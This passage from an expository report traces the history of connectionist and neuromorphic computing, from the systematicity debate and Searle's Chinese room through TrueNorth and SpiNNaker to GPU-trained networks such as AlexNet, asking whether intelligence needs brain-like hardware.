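Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, had a deeper objection to connectionism. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property of thought systematicity. A symbolic system has it automatically, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts, put together by the same rule. In a network with one node for each thought, the two nodes share no parts, so a designer could include one without the other.

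Reasoning gives similar examples. A network of this kind could infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went" and from a sentence listing four people, but not from one listing three. People do not have gaps like that. A designer could build only systematic networks, but the theory would still not explain why natural minds are always systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of only one mechanism that would guarantee systematicity, a system of structured symbols. They concluded that a network either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a symbolic system. In the second case, they argued, connectionism describes how the symbolic system is implemented and leaves the symbolic theory of thought unchanged.

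Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who had contributed to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, answered that symbols are only an approximation. He thought exact laws of thought would be found at a level between neurons and symbols, where a concept is a pattern over many units and changes somewhat with its context. The pattern for coffee in a can, for example, differs from the pattern for coffee in a person. Logical rules would then describe the network's overall behavior roughly, as Newton's laws describe large objects whose particles obey quantum mechanics. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how inference could work if meanings shift. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing both times.

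Smolensky still had to show how patterns could represent who loves whom. Adding the pattern for John to the pattern for the girl gives the same total for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". In 1990 he proposed multiplying each pattern by another pattern that stands for its role. For example, John might be (1, 2), the girl (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). Multiplying every number in a pattern by every number in its role's pattern gives a small grid, and the network adds the two grids together.

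| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| The girl as loved one | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: John loves the girl | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum for the reverse: the girl loves John | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and later units can recover the parts. To find the lover in the first thought, they multiply each row by (1, 1) and add the products, which gives 2 and 4. Halving these gives (1, 2), the pattern for John.

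Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the sum does not contain John's pattern as a separate item, so the pattern cannot cause anything in the way a stored symbol can. The recovery step weakens this objection, because it lets later units respond to who the lover is. But Smolensky had designed the scheme to be systematic, so it did not explain why brains are systematic. The dispute was still open when *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that researchers had proposed quite a number of models and that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

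Neither answer would settle whether intelligence needs brain-like hardware, because the dispute is about how a mind organises information. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept that the brain is massively parallel. They pointed out that even in a VAX, a common computer of the time, electrical activity spreads through almost the whole machine at once while it runs a serial program.

### The Churchlands and Searle

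In January 1990, *Scientific American* published a debate on whether machines could think. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, argued that brain-like machines might. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued that no machine could think just by running a program, whether serial or parallel. Both sides rejected the Turing test as proof of a mind. A machine passes this test if people cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's.

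Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, accepted that a conventional computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time could in principle produce any response pattern that follows rules, presumably including a person's. They argued against serial, rule-following machines because these had done badly in practice. Programs that recognised objects took far longer than animals do, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. And the more knowledge a program stored, the harder it was to find the relevant piece in time. They concluded that such machines had "the wrong architecture" for the job.

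They contrasted this with a three-layer network like the one for the staircase light, only larger. Its units all work at once, so an answer takes the same time whether each layer has four units or a hundred million, and however complex the function. This is true only if every unit has its own hardware, which units in most networks of the time lacked. A more complex function may also need many more units, which the comparison leaves out. The Churchlands themselves noted that brains are very bad at calculations that repeat a small operation millions of times, and expected conventional machines to remain vital for those.

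All this concerns intelligence, and it supports at most the claim that intelligence needs parallel, brain-like machines in practice. Even that support is limited, because the machines of 1990 fell far short of Hans Moravec's estimate of the speed needed to match a brain. A vision program could therefore be expected to run slowly on any architecture.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) argues instead that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. He imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to assemble answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. He reasons that programs only manipulate symbols by their shape, that minds have thoughts with meaning, and that manipulating shapes is not enough to produce meaning. He answers the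 objection that the whole room understands Chinese by saying that he could memorise the rule book, work outdoors and still not understand the language.

Searle assumes in his thought experiment that the answers are perfect. A machine could therefore have human-level intelligence, as this report uses the term, and still lack what Searle calls understanding. In the 1990 article, he ties understanding closely to consciousness.

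The Churchlands thought Searle had assumed what he needed to prove, that manipulating symbols cannot produce meaning. They compared his argument to an imagined objection to James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed in the 1860s that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and declares Maxwell refuted. The magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but their frequency is about 10^15 times too low to see. Searle answered that magnets have physical effects, while symbols as such have none except to determine the program's next step. The man in the room could decide that the same symbols stood for chess moves, and nothing in the program would make him wrong.

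The most direct clash over parallel hardware came when the Churchlands claimed that networks escape Searle's argument because they do not work by applying rules to symbols. Searle replied that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, by the simulation argument at the beginning of this report, and that researchers already ran most of their networks on serial machines. He also replaced the room in his argument with a gym full of people who speak only English and act out the units and connections of a network. Together they produce good answers in Chinese, but none of them understands the answers.

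The Churchlands pointed out that no single neuron understands English either. They added that a gym on the scale of a brain, which has 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, would need at least 10^14 people, the population of over 10,000 Earths. They saw no reason to rule out that such a gym would think if it copied all the brain's pathways. Searle allowed that a system of that size might have new mental features, but said that they would not be due to computation.

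He was right that serial and parallel machines can compute the same functions. But this makes parallel hardware irrelevant to consciousness only if consciousness depends solely on computing the right function. If it depends on physical processes, a parallel machine might have something that a serial simulation lacks. He believed that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that a simulation of them would no more be conscious than a simulated stomach would digest pizza. To be conscious, another system would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power but need not share its parts. He left open whether silicon could do it.

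Searle argued that consciousness requires certain hardware, but he didn't require that hardware to resemble a brain. The Churchlands replied that only experiments could show which of the brain's powers matter, and mentioned Carver Mead's artificial retina, which worked without any of the brain's chemicals.

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it. He treats intelligence as separate from consciousness and says a machine might be intelligent without being conscious.

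### The Connection Machine

W. Daniel Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a parallel computer, as a graduate student at MIT. He wanted a computer that could search a large store of common-sense knowledge without slowing down as the store grew. He described the design in a 1985 book, *The Connection Machine*, and co-founded the company Thinking Machines to build and sell the machine.

The first model, the CM-1, had up to 65,536 very simple processors. Each worked on one bit at a time and had 4,096 bits of memory beside it. For example, each processor could hold the facts about one animal, and a user could search for animals that are grey and heavier than a horse. A controlling computer sends every processor an instruction to check the colour, and those whose animal isn't grey switch off. It then sends an instruction to check the weight. Two checks are enough for 65,536 animals, while a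 serial program without an index would go through them one by one. The processors could also send messages to each other through a network, so software could connect them in whatever pattern a problem required.

The Connection Machine resembles a brain in having many simple units with memory close by. But its processors were digital, shared a clock and all carried out the same instruction, as in the SIMD machines to which the report traced the GPU. Hillis's first use for it was symbolic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn list it among the serious proposals for running symbolic systems in parallel.

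Customers mostly used the machines for scientific calculation and for searching text. The later CM-2 added chips for fast arithmetic on decimal numbers, and the CM-5 of 1991 replaced the one-bit processors with standard microprocessors. In June 1993, a CM-5 at Los Alamos topped the first Top500 list of the world's fastest computers, at about 60 billion arithmetic operations a second. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year, after competition grew and government support for its sales shrank.

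Even that machine was more than a thousand times slower than Moravec's estimate for a brain, so its failure to think is weak evidence against brain-like hardware. Its speed at physics calculations did not support the case for such hardware.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for much of the Connection Machine through a programme called Strategic Computing. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the programme's cost at about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993. Japan had announced a large project on intelligent computers shortly before the programme began, and DARPA's leaders wanted to stay ahead.

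In its 1983 plan, DARPA asked for $600 million over the first five years. It would develop faster chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time, then combine them in three military systems: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. According to Roland and Shiman, the hope was for machines that ran ten billion instructions a second and could see, hear, speak and think like a person. By Moravec's figures, that speed is enough to match the processing of about ten retinas.

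Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that used a video camera and a laser scanner to find the road. In its first public demonstration, in 1985, it covered about a kilometre at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. It later drove 4.5 kilometres of paved road at up to 10 kilometres an hour, and reached 20 kilometres an hour in some tests.

Its vision program was unreliable, however. Roland and Shiman describe how its performance varied from day to day as the light changed. Tree shadows, patches of new asphalt, and dirt that other vehicles had carried onto the road all caused errors. The truck had far more computing power than Moravec's Stanford Cart, but it had much the same trouble with shadows.

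DARPA ended work on the vehicle in 1988. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who had taken charge of the agency's computing office the year before, doubted that AI research was ready to use so much money and cut its budget heavily. He had written an essay on the new connectionism for the same issue of Daedalus as Papert. The programme's managers had also failed to combine its separate projects into a thinking machine. DARPA turned increasingly to fast computers for science, and a wider federal programme for high-performance computing took over this work in the early 1990s.

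Strategic Computing produced useful parallel machines but not general machine intelligence. Research on speech recognition also advanced during the same years. This counts against the idea that parallel hardware was the only thing missing, since DARPA paid for the hardware and computer vision was still unreliable. But it leaves open whether much more computing power, or a different kind of program, would have been enough.

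At Carnegie Mellon University, Dean Pomerleau built a neural network called ALVINN to steer the university's DARPA-funded self-driving van. He described it in *ALVINN: An Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network* (1989). The first version took in a camera picture of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and used 29 hidden units to choose among 45 steering directions. It learned by backpropagation from simulated road pictures, without rules for finding the edge of a road, and then drove the van along a 400-metre path through trees at half a metre a second.

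That was slower than Martin Marietta's truck. But later versions learned from a few minutes of watching a person drive, and by the early 1990s one of them had steered a second vehicle, a converted Army Humvee, on a highway at about 90 kilometres an hour. Faster computers and better cameras helped, so the comparison with the truck is not a fair test of learning against hand-written rules. The van carried a parallel computer called Warp, but ALVINN did not need special hardware and could also run on the van's ordinary workstations.

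## 1989–2018: the first brain-like chips and what they showed

Most connectionists simulated their networks on ordinary computers. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, tried to build the circuits of a nervous system directly in silicon, and called such systems "neuromorphic". In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he explained why they should need far less energy than digital logic.

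### Mead's argument from energy

A microprocessor of 1990 did about 10 million operations a second on one watt. Mead estimated that the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, which makes 10^16 operations a second on a few watts. By this estimate, the brain was about a billion times as efficient as the chip. He expected chips to become another hundred times as efficient before transistors became too small to work. Even with that improvement, a digital machine would need 10 megawatts to do as many operations a second as one brain.

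Switching one transistor took only about a millionth of the energy of a full digital operation, so the transistors themselves were not the source of the waste. Mead traced it to two causes. Charging the wires between transistors raised the energy used by a factor of about 100, and a digital chip switched about 10,000 transistors for each operation.

Designers can reduce the first loss by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. Mead pointed out that this works for digital chips too, and that his group had used it to cut their power consumption by a factor of 10 to 100. He proposed reducing the second loss by using the physics of the transistor to do arithmetic. If three synapses feed currents of 2, 3 and 5 nanoamps into one wire, the wire carries 10 nanoamps, so the circuit has added three numbers without an adder. A capacitor attached to the wire adds up the current over time. At low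 voltages, the current through a transistor grows exponentially with the voltage that controls it, much as the current through a nerve membrane does. Because e^a × e^b = e^(a+b), a circuit can multiply two currents by adding two voltages.

Misha Mahowald, who worked with Mead, used such circuits to build a silicon retina. Resistors link each point to its six neighbours, so the voltage at each point settles at an average of the brightness around it, weighted towards nearer points. Each point outputs the difference between its own brightness and that average, so the retina responds strongly to an edge and hardly at all to an evenly lit wall. Mead estimated that chips of this kind used about a ten-thousandth as much energy per operation as a digital design in the same technology, but still 100,000 times as much as the brain.

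No two transistors in an analog circuit match exactly, so Mahowald's retina produced a random pattern when it faced a blank surface. Mead noted that neurons vary even more, and argued that brains compensate by constantly adapting. A later retina from his group could adapt under ultraviolet light, which let charge move on or off a transistor at each point until the outputs nearly matched.

Mead's forecast for digital chips was too pessimistic. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. At that rate, 10^16 operations a second take 7 kilowatts, not the 10 megawatts Mead forecast. One event at a synapse may equal several GPU operations, and the 7-kilowatt figure leaves out the memory wall, but Mead's error is still large.

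In *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), Mead acknowledged that neural networks on general-purpose machines had drawn the most attention, while low-power chips modelled on biological senses had only recently reached the market. He still thought an analog chip could run a large trained network with a ten-thousandth of the power a digital chip uses. But noise builds up as a signal passes through analog stages, and engineers had tried the idea only at small scale.

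### A spiking neuron on a chip

Most later neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send spikes, as most neurons do. A common model of such a unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −V + R × I

V is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, I is the current flowing in from its synapses, and R is its resistance. The time constant τ (tau) sets how slowly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to 0.

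An analog chip can do this with a capacitor that fills and leaks. A digital chip calculates V in small time steps of length Δt:

new V = V + (Δt/τ) × (R × I − V)

Suppose τ is 10 milliseconds, each step lasts 2 milliseconds, R × I is 20 millivolts and the threshold is 10 millivolts. Each step then moves V a fifth of the way to 20 millivolts.

1. After 2 milliseconds, V has risen from 0 to 4 millivolts.
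2. After 4 milliseconds, V is 4 + 0.2 × 16, or 7.2.
3. After 6 milliseconds, V is 7.2 + 0.2 × 12.8, or about 9.8.
4. After 8 milliseconds, V reaches 11.8. This is above the threshold, so the neuron spikes and V goes back to 0.

With a steady input, the neuron repeats this cycle 125 times a second. If R × I is only 9 millivolts, V levels off there and the neuron never fires.

The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to timing. Suppose each incoming spike adds 6 millivolts at once. If two spikes arrive 2 milliseconds apart, the voltage from the first has fallen to 4.8 millivolts when the second arrives, and the total of 10.8 makes the neuron fire. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, about 2 millivolts remain from the first, and the total of about 8 is too low to make it fire.

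### How much computing does a brain do?

Hans Moravec thought that speed mattered much more than the kind of machine. He believed a conventional computer with the right program could do a brain's work at 10^14 instructions a second, a figure he had estimated from the retina.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a higher figure, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he also scaled up from a simulation of the brain regions that locate sounds. That gave about 10^14, but he adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He allowed 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind.

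Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared such methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach each synapse and by the number of arithmetic operations needed per spike.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
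| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^13 | 10^17 |

None of the inputs varies by more than a factor of 100, but together they make the estimates vary by a factor of 10,000. Much of the disagreement between writers comes from the firing rates they assume. Mead assumed ten pulses a second at each synapse and Carlsmith at most one, while Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the chemistry inside a cell a machine would have to copy.

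Carlsmith also considered a physical limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 below 10%.

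These estimates assume that the right software exists, and Carlsmith warned that it might be very hard to create, so they can't show that a fast enough computer will be intelligent. But they weaken the claim that human-level machine intelligence needs brain-like hardware in practice, because supercomputers had already passed 10^17 operations a second when he wrote.

### DARPA's SyNAPSE programme

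DARPA tried the other approach in 2008, when it began a programme called Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. According to DARPA's *Program Summary*, the aim was to develop low-power neuromorphic computers that "scale to biological levels". The agency thought programmable machines were a million to a billion times less efficient than living systems in complex, real-world surroundings.

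The first contracts went to HRL Laboratories, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, according to *The SyNAPSE Neuromorphic Machine Technology Project Begins*. IBM's first award was nearly $5 million. Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* puts DARPA's eventual contribution to IBM's chip at $53.5 million, and IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM Got Brainlike Efficiency From the TrueNorth Chip* puts the whole programme at more than $100 million.

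Hewlett-Packard planned a chip based on memristors, tiny devices whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. A memristor keeps its resistance without power, so it can store the strength of a synapse right beside a processor. A Boston University team was writing its software, MoNETA, which DARPA hoped to use first in military scout vehicles. In *The Brain of a New Machine*, team members Versace and Chandler (2010) promised that powerful brain-like systems would run on cheap, widely available hardware within five years.

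They made both versions of the hardware claim in the same article. They first wrote that researchers had long suspected that real AI "can't be done on traditional hardware". Later they conceded that it could hypothetically run on such hardware, but said it would need a huge cluster of GPUs and as much power as a college town. They blamed the memory wall, since a single rat neuron may have 8,000 synapses to update.

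Versace and Chandler also rejected the idea that more computing power would be enough. By 2007, a thumbnail-sized chip could match the processing power of Deep Blue, yet they thought this had brought AI no closer. In that year's DARPA race for self-driving cars, vehicles full of computers could not cope with obstacles the size of a breadbox. The example shows that speed is not enough without suitable software, but not that the hardware was the wrong kind. Within two years of their article, neural networks on graphics chips were setting records in image recognition.

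### The cat-scale simulation

IBM's team, led by Dharmendra Modha, first simulated its networks on a conventional supercomputer. In November 2009 Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The simulation had about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, and ran on Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

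Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival simulation project called Blue Brain, sent IBM an open letter calling the work a hoax. His main scientific objection, quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), was that the program used "point neurons". A point neuron represents a cell as a single voltage, like the leaky unit above, and leaves out the cell's branches and the many kinds of channel in its membrane.

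Modha had already said that the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. His claim was about the number of neurons and synapses, although the word "cat" led people to imagine more. Markram's objection does not show that the missing branches matter for intelligence, since nobody had built a detailed model that behaved like an animal either. Markram himself had announced that year that people could build a human brain within ten years. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* points out that his attack cast doubt on the whole enterprise, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

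### TrueNorth

IBM produced its main SyNAPSE chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It has 5.4 billion transistors in 4,096 cores, and each core has 256 neurons and 256 input lines. A programmable synapse sits wherever an input line crosses a neuron, so each core has 256 × 256, or 65,536, synapses. The whole chip has about a million neurons, roughly as many as a honeybee, and about 268 million synapses.

When a spike arrives on an input line, the core finds the neurons with an active synapse on that line and adds a stored weight to each one's voltage. About a thousand times a second, the core applies the leak and compares every voltage with its threshold. A neuron that reaches its threshold sends a spike through the chip's network to an input line on the same core or another one. The circuits do little when no spikes arrive, and the weights never leave the core.

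TrueNorth used digital neurons instead of Mead's analog arithmetic. According to IEEE Spectrum, this let IBM avoid problems with mismatched parts and temperature, and use a much more recent manufacturing process. The chip also behaved exactly like its software simulator, so programmers could write applications before the chip was built.

In the main demonstration, the TrueNorth chip detected people, cyclists, cars and trucks in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second, using 63 milliwatts. IBM's team reported in *Science* that a general-purpose microprocessor running the same spiking network needed about 176,000 times as much energy. That comparison favours TrueNorth, because the microprocessor had to simulate spiking neurons one at a time, and nobody would choose that method to find cars on an ordinary computer. Defense One's *5 billion-transistor chip functions like a human brain* (2014)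 reports that DARPA claimed a saving of about a hundredfold over existing chips in pattern recognition.

Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who then directed AI research at Facebook, wrote in an email quoted in *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says* (2014) that the video task "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning". He doubted that the design would ever outpace the fastest commercial processors. Terrence Sejnowski, who had built NETtalk, disagreed and compared TrueNorth to the first transistor.

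At a talk at MIT the next year, LeCun objected that spiking networks had not beaten any existing benchmark, according to an attendee's account in *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry* (2015). In *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), he still advised engineers to take inspiration from the brain, but not to copy it. His example was Clément Ader, who modelled an aeroplane on a bat. Ader had briefly got an earlier aeroplane off the ground in 1890, 13 years before the Wright brothers flew.

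One technical obstacle was that a spike is all or nothing. A unit in an ordinary network can output 0.62 in a single step, but a spiking neuron may need many steps to express that number as a firing rate. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Brain-Inspired Chip Tested on Deep Learning* describes how this slows image recognition. Backpropagation is also harder, because a small change to a weight usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires.

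In 2016 Esser, Merolla, Arthur and others at IBM published a way round both problems. They trained networks on conventional computers, keeping a precise copy of each weight but rounding it to −1, 0 or 1 whenever the network processed a picture. They used an approximate slope for the all-or-nothing spike so that backpropagation could still pass errors back. Then they loaded the rounded weights onto TrueNorth.

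The networks came close to the best published accuracy on several standard vision and speech tests. They processed 1,200 to 2,600 frames a second using 25 to 275 milliwatts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a network on one chip classified about 83% of the pictures correctly, and a larger network on several chips classified about 89% correctly. Conventional networks had passed 90%.

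This was a good answer to LeCun's complaint about benchmarks. It also showed that TrueNorth did best when its programmers adopted the methods of conventional neural networks, including training the weights on conventional machines, because the chip could not learn them itself.

### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, supported two brain-like machines of very different designs. Its first leader, Markram, planned to simulate a whole human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. Afterwards the project concentrated on providing computers, data and software for brain research.

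SpiNNaker, designed by Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester, uses ordinary digital processor cores of a type found in mobile phones. Each core runs a program that simulates a few hundred neurons, so researchers can change the neuron model by changing the program. Furber told IEEE Spectrum that his main aim was to understand biology, so he accepted a less efficient machine in return for this flexibility. By 2018 SpiNNaker had a million cores, connected by a special network that delivers a very small message for each spike.

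BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, is closer to Mead's approach. Its neurons are analog circuits on whole silicon wafers, and each can have up to 16,000 synaptic inputs. The small circuits charge and discharge about 10,000 times as fast as living cells, so an experiment can cover a day of brain activity in about nine seconds. This speed is useful for studying slow processes such as learning. By 2016 the Heidelberg machine had 20 wafers with about four million neurons in total.

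Both machines worked, and outside researchers could use them over the internet. In 2018 Sacha van Albada and colleagues ran a model of a small piece of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, on SpiNNaker and on a conventional computer cluster. To match the cluster's accuracy, SpiNNaker had to run 20 times slower than living tissue. The cluster at its fastest ran about three times slower than living tissue. At the cluster's most energy-efficient setting, the two used similar amounts of energy per synaptic event, so SpiNNaker's design did not guarantee an energy advantage. Programmers later made SpiNNaker much faster on this model.

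BrainScaleS had the same mismatch problem as Mahowald's retina. When Sebastian Schmitt and colleagues (2017) trained a network on an ordinary computer and copied it onto a wafer, the network became worse at recognising handwritten digits. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by continuing the training while the network ran on the wafer, so that the weights adjusted to that wafer's faults. This supports Mead's view that adaptation can make up for imprecise parts.

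### Energy and intelligence

Versace and Chandler list SyNAPSE's hardware targets beside figures for the human cortex. TrueNorth covers about 4.3 square centimetres, so its results per square centimetre can go in the same table.

| Per square centimetre | Human cortex | SyNAPSE target | TrueNorth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^6 | 10^6 | about 2 × 10^5 |
| Synapses | 10^10 | 10^10 | about 6 × 10^7 |
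| Power | 2 milliwatts | 100 milliwatts | about 20 milliwatts |

TrueNorth easily met the power target, partly because it had so few synapses to drive. IBM and its partners ultimately wanted a shoebox-sized, one-kilowatt machine with 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain, according to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*. At TrueNorth's density, that many synapses would take about 370,000 chips, and the chips alone would use 26 kilowatts. Modha (2014) hoped to build an intermediate machine with a trillion synapses, which would have used 4 kilowatts including its supporting equipment. A hundred of those machines would need 400 kilowatts, or 20,000 times the power of a brain.

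Brain-like chips did save energy on smaller jobs. TrueNorth classified video using less power than a small torch, which supports the claim that battery-powered sensors need brain-like hardware in practice. But the largest reported savings came from comparisons with general-purpose processors simulating spikes, and TrueNorth still relied on conventional computers for training.

None of these machines came close to being tested for general intelligence. TrueNorth sorted pictures and sounds into categories that people had chosen, and researchers used SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS mainly to study models of brain tissue. One reason was the machines' size. IBM's 16-chip system had 16 million neurons, about one for every 5,000 in a human brain, so it could not have refuted the idea that a much larger machine of the same kind would be intelligent. Another reason was that no one knew what program such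 a machine should run.

The Boston team had proposed a modest first test in which MoNETA would learn to find a hidden platform in a water maze, as laboratory rats do, without anyone programming the route. MoNETA was meant to run on Hewlett-Packard's memristor chip, which the company never brought to market.

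## 2012–2026: neural networks reach high performance on conventional chips

While IBM was developing TrueNorth, other researchers got much better results by running ordinary neural networks on GPUs. Manufacturers had designed these chips for video games, where drawing a picture means doing the same simple arithmetic for many points. Neural networks need very similar arithmetic.

### A layer as a matrix multiplication

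A layer might have two pictures to process and two units, A and B, each connected to three points of a picture. For each picture, a unit multiplies the brightness of each point by its weight for that point and adds the products.

| | Picture 1: 1, 2, 0 | Picture 2: 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A, weights 2, 0, −1 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 6 + 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Unit B, weights 1, 3, 1 | 1 + 6 + 0 = 7 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |

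The weights form one grid of numbers, or matrix, and the pictures form another. This calculation is a matrix multiplication, written Y = WX, where W contains the weights, X the pictures and Y the four results.

The four results don't depend on each other, so a chip with enough circuits can do all 12 multiplications at once and then add the products in pairs, which takes two more rounds. A layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs needs 100 million multiplications to process 100 pictures, but its serial depth is only 11, with one round of multiplying and ten of adding. The layers must run in order, because the outputs of each are the inputs of the next. A ten-layer network still needs only ten steps of the kind Feldman and Ballard counted, far fewer than the 100 they allowed the brain.

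Processing many pictures together also helps with the memory wall, because the chip can fetch a weight once and use it for all 100 pictures. Training benefits in the same way, since backpropagation consists mostly of more multiplications with the same matrices. In Feng's brain simulation, by contrast, the processors did very little arithmetic with each number they fetched.

### From 16,000 processor cores to 12 GPUs

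Google first tried to train very large networks on ordinary processors. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores to train a nine-layer network with a billion connections. The network trained for three days on 10 million unlabelled pictures from YouTube videos. The program adjusted the weights so that the network could reconstruct each picture from the activity of its units, while keeping most of that activity low.

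The team then checked whether any single unit responded to faces. The best one distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The network had learned to detect faces from the pictures of them in its training data. When the researchers removed those pictures, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter's.

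A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a similar network on three machines with four GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Andrew Ng of Stanford worked on both projects.

| | Google's network | GPU network | Larger GPU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main processors | 16,000 ordinary cores | 12 GPUs | 64 GPUs |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11 billion |
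| Training time | 3 days | a couple of days | about 3 days |
| Best face unit | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

The table shows how much cheaper GPUs made this kind of experiment. The Register (2013), citing *Wired*, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The table does not prove that GPUs made face detection more accurate, because the networks and test pictures differed slightly.

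The team's first program ran at 300 billion operations a second on chips capable of more than a trillion. Each unit in the network was connected to only a small patch of the picture, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero, and the fastest multiplication programs were written for matrices without all those zeros. The researchers therefore changed the network by grouping the units into blocks, with every unit in a block connected to the same patch. This turned the calculation into many small multiplications without the zeros and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion operations a second.

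Connecting the machines was also difficult. A GPU could work out the changes to 250 million weights in milliseconds per picture, but copying those changes to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues had to use much faster links of a type common in supercomputers.

More computing power did not always improve results. The best units in the 11-billion-weight network were worse at detecting faces, bodies and cats than those in the smaller network, and the team suggested that networks this large might need new algorithms.

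### AlexNet

A smaller network trained on labelled pictures produced the result that convinced most computer-vision researchers. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program makes five guesses for each picture, and it counts as an error if all five are wrong. The Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

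The team also tested the network on pictures from the 2010 contest. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) gives an error rate of 18.9% with five guesses per picture and 39.7% with one, while the full paper gives slightly lower figures. The network had 60 million weights and took six days to train on two GPUs, according to *TensorFlow* (2016), a paper on Google's machine-learning software.

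AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A group of weights that detects a vertical edge in one corner can detect one anywhere. Around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima based this design on studies of the visual cortex, and in 1989 Yann LeCun combined it with backpropagation. Part of AlexNet's algorithm was therefore inspired by the brain, but the network ran on graphics processors made for video games.

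GPUs were one of several changes since 1989. ImageNet provided 1.2 million labelled training pictures, and the Toronto team used units that learn faster and methods that keep a network from just memorising its examples. Without these advances, the same GPUs would probably have produced worse results.

### The transformer

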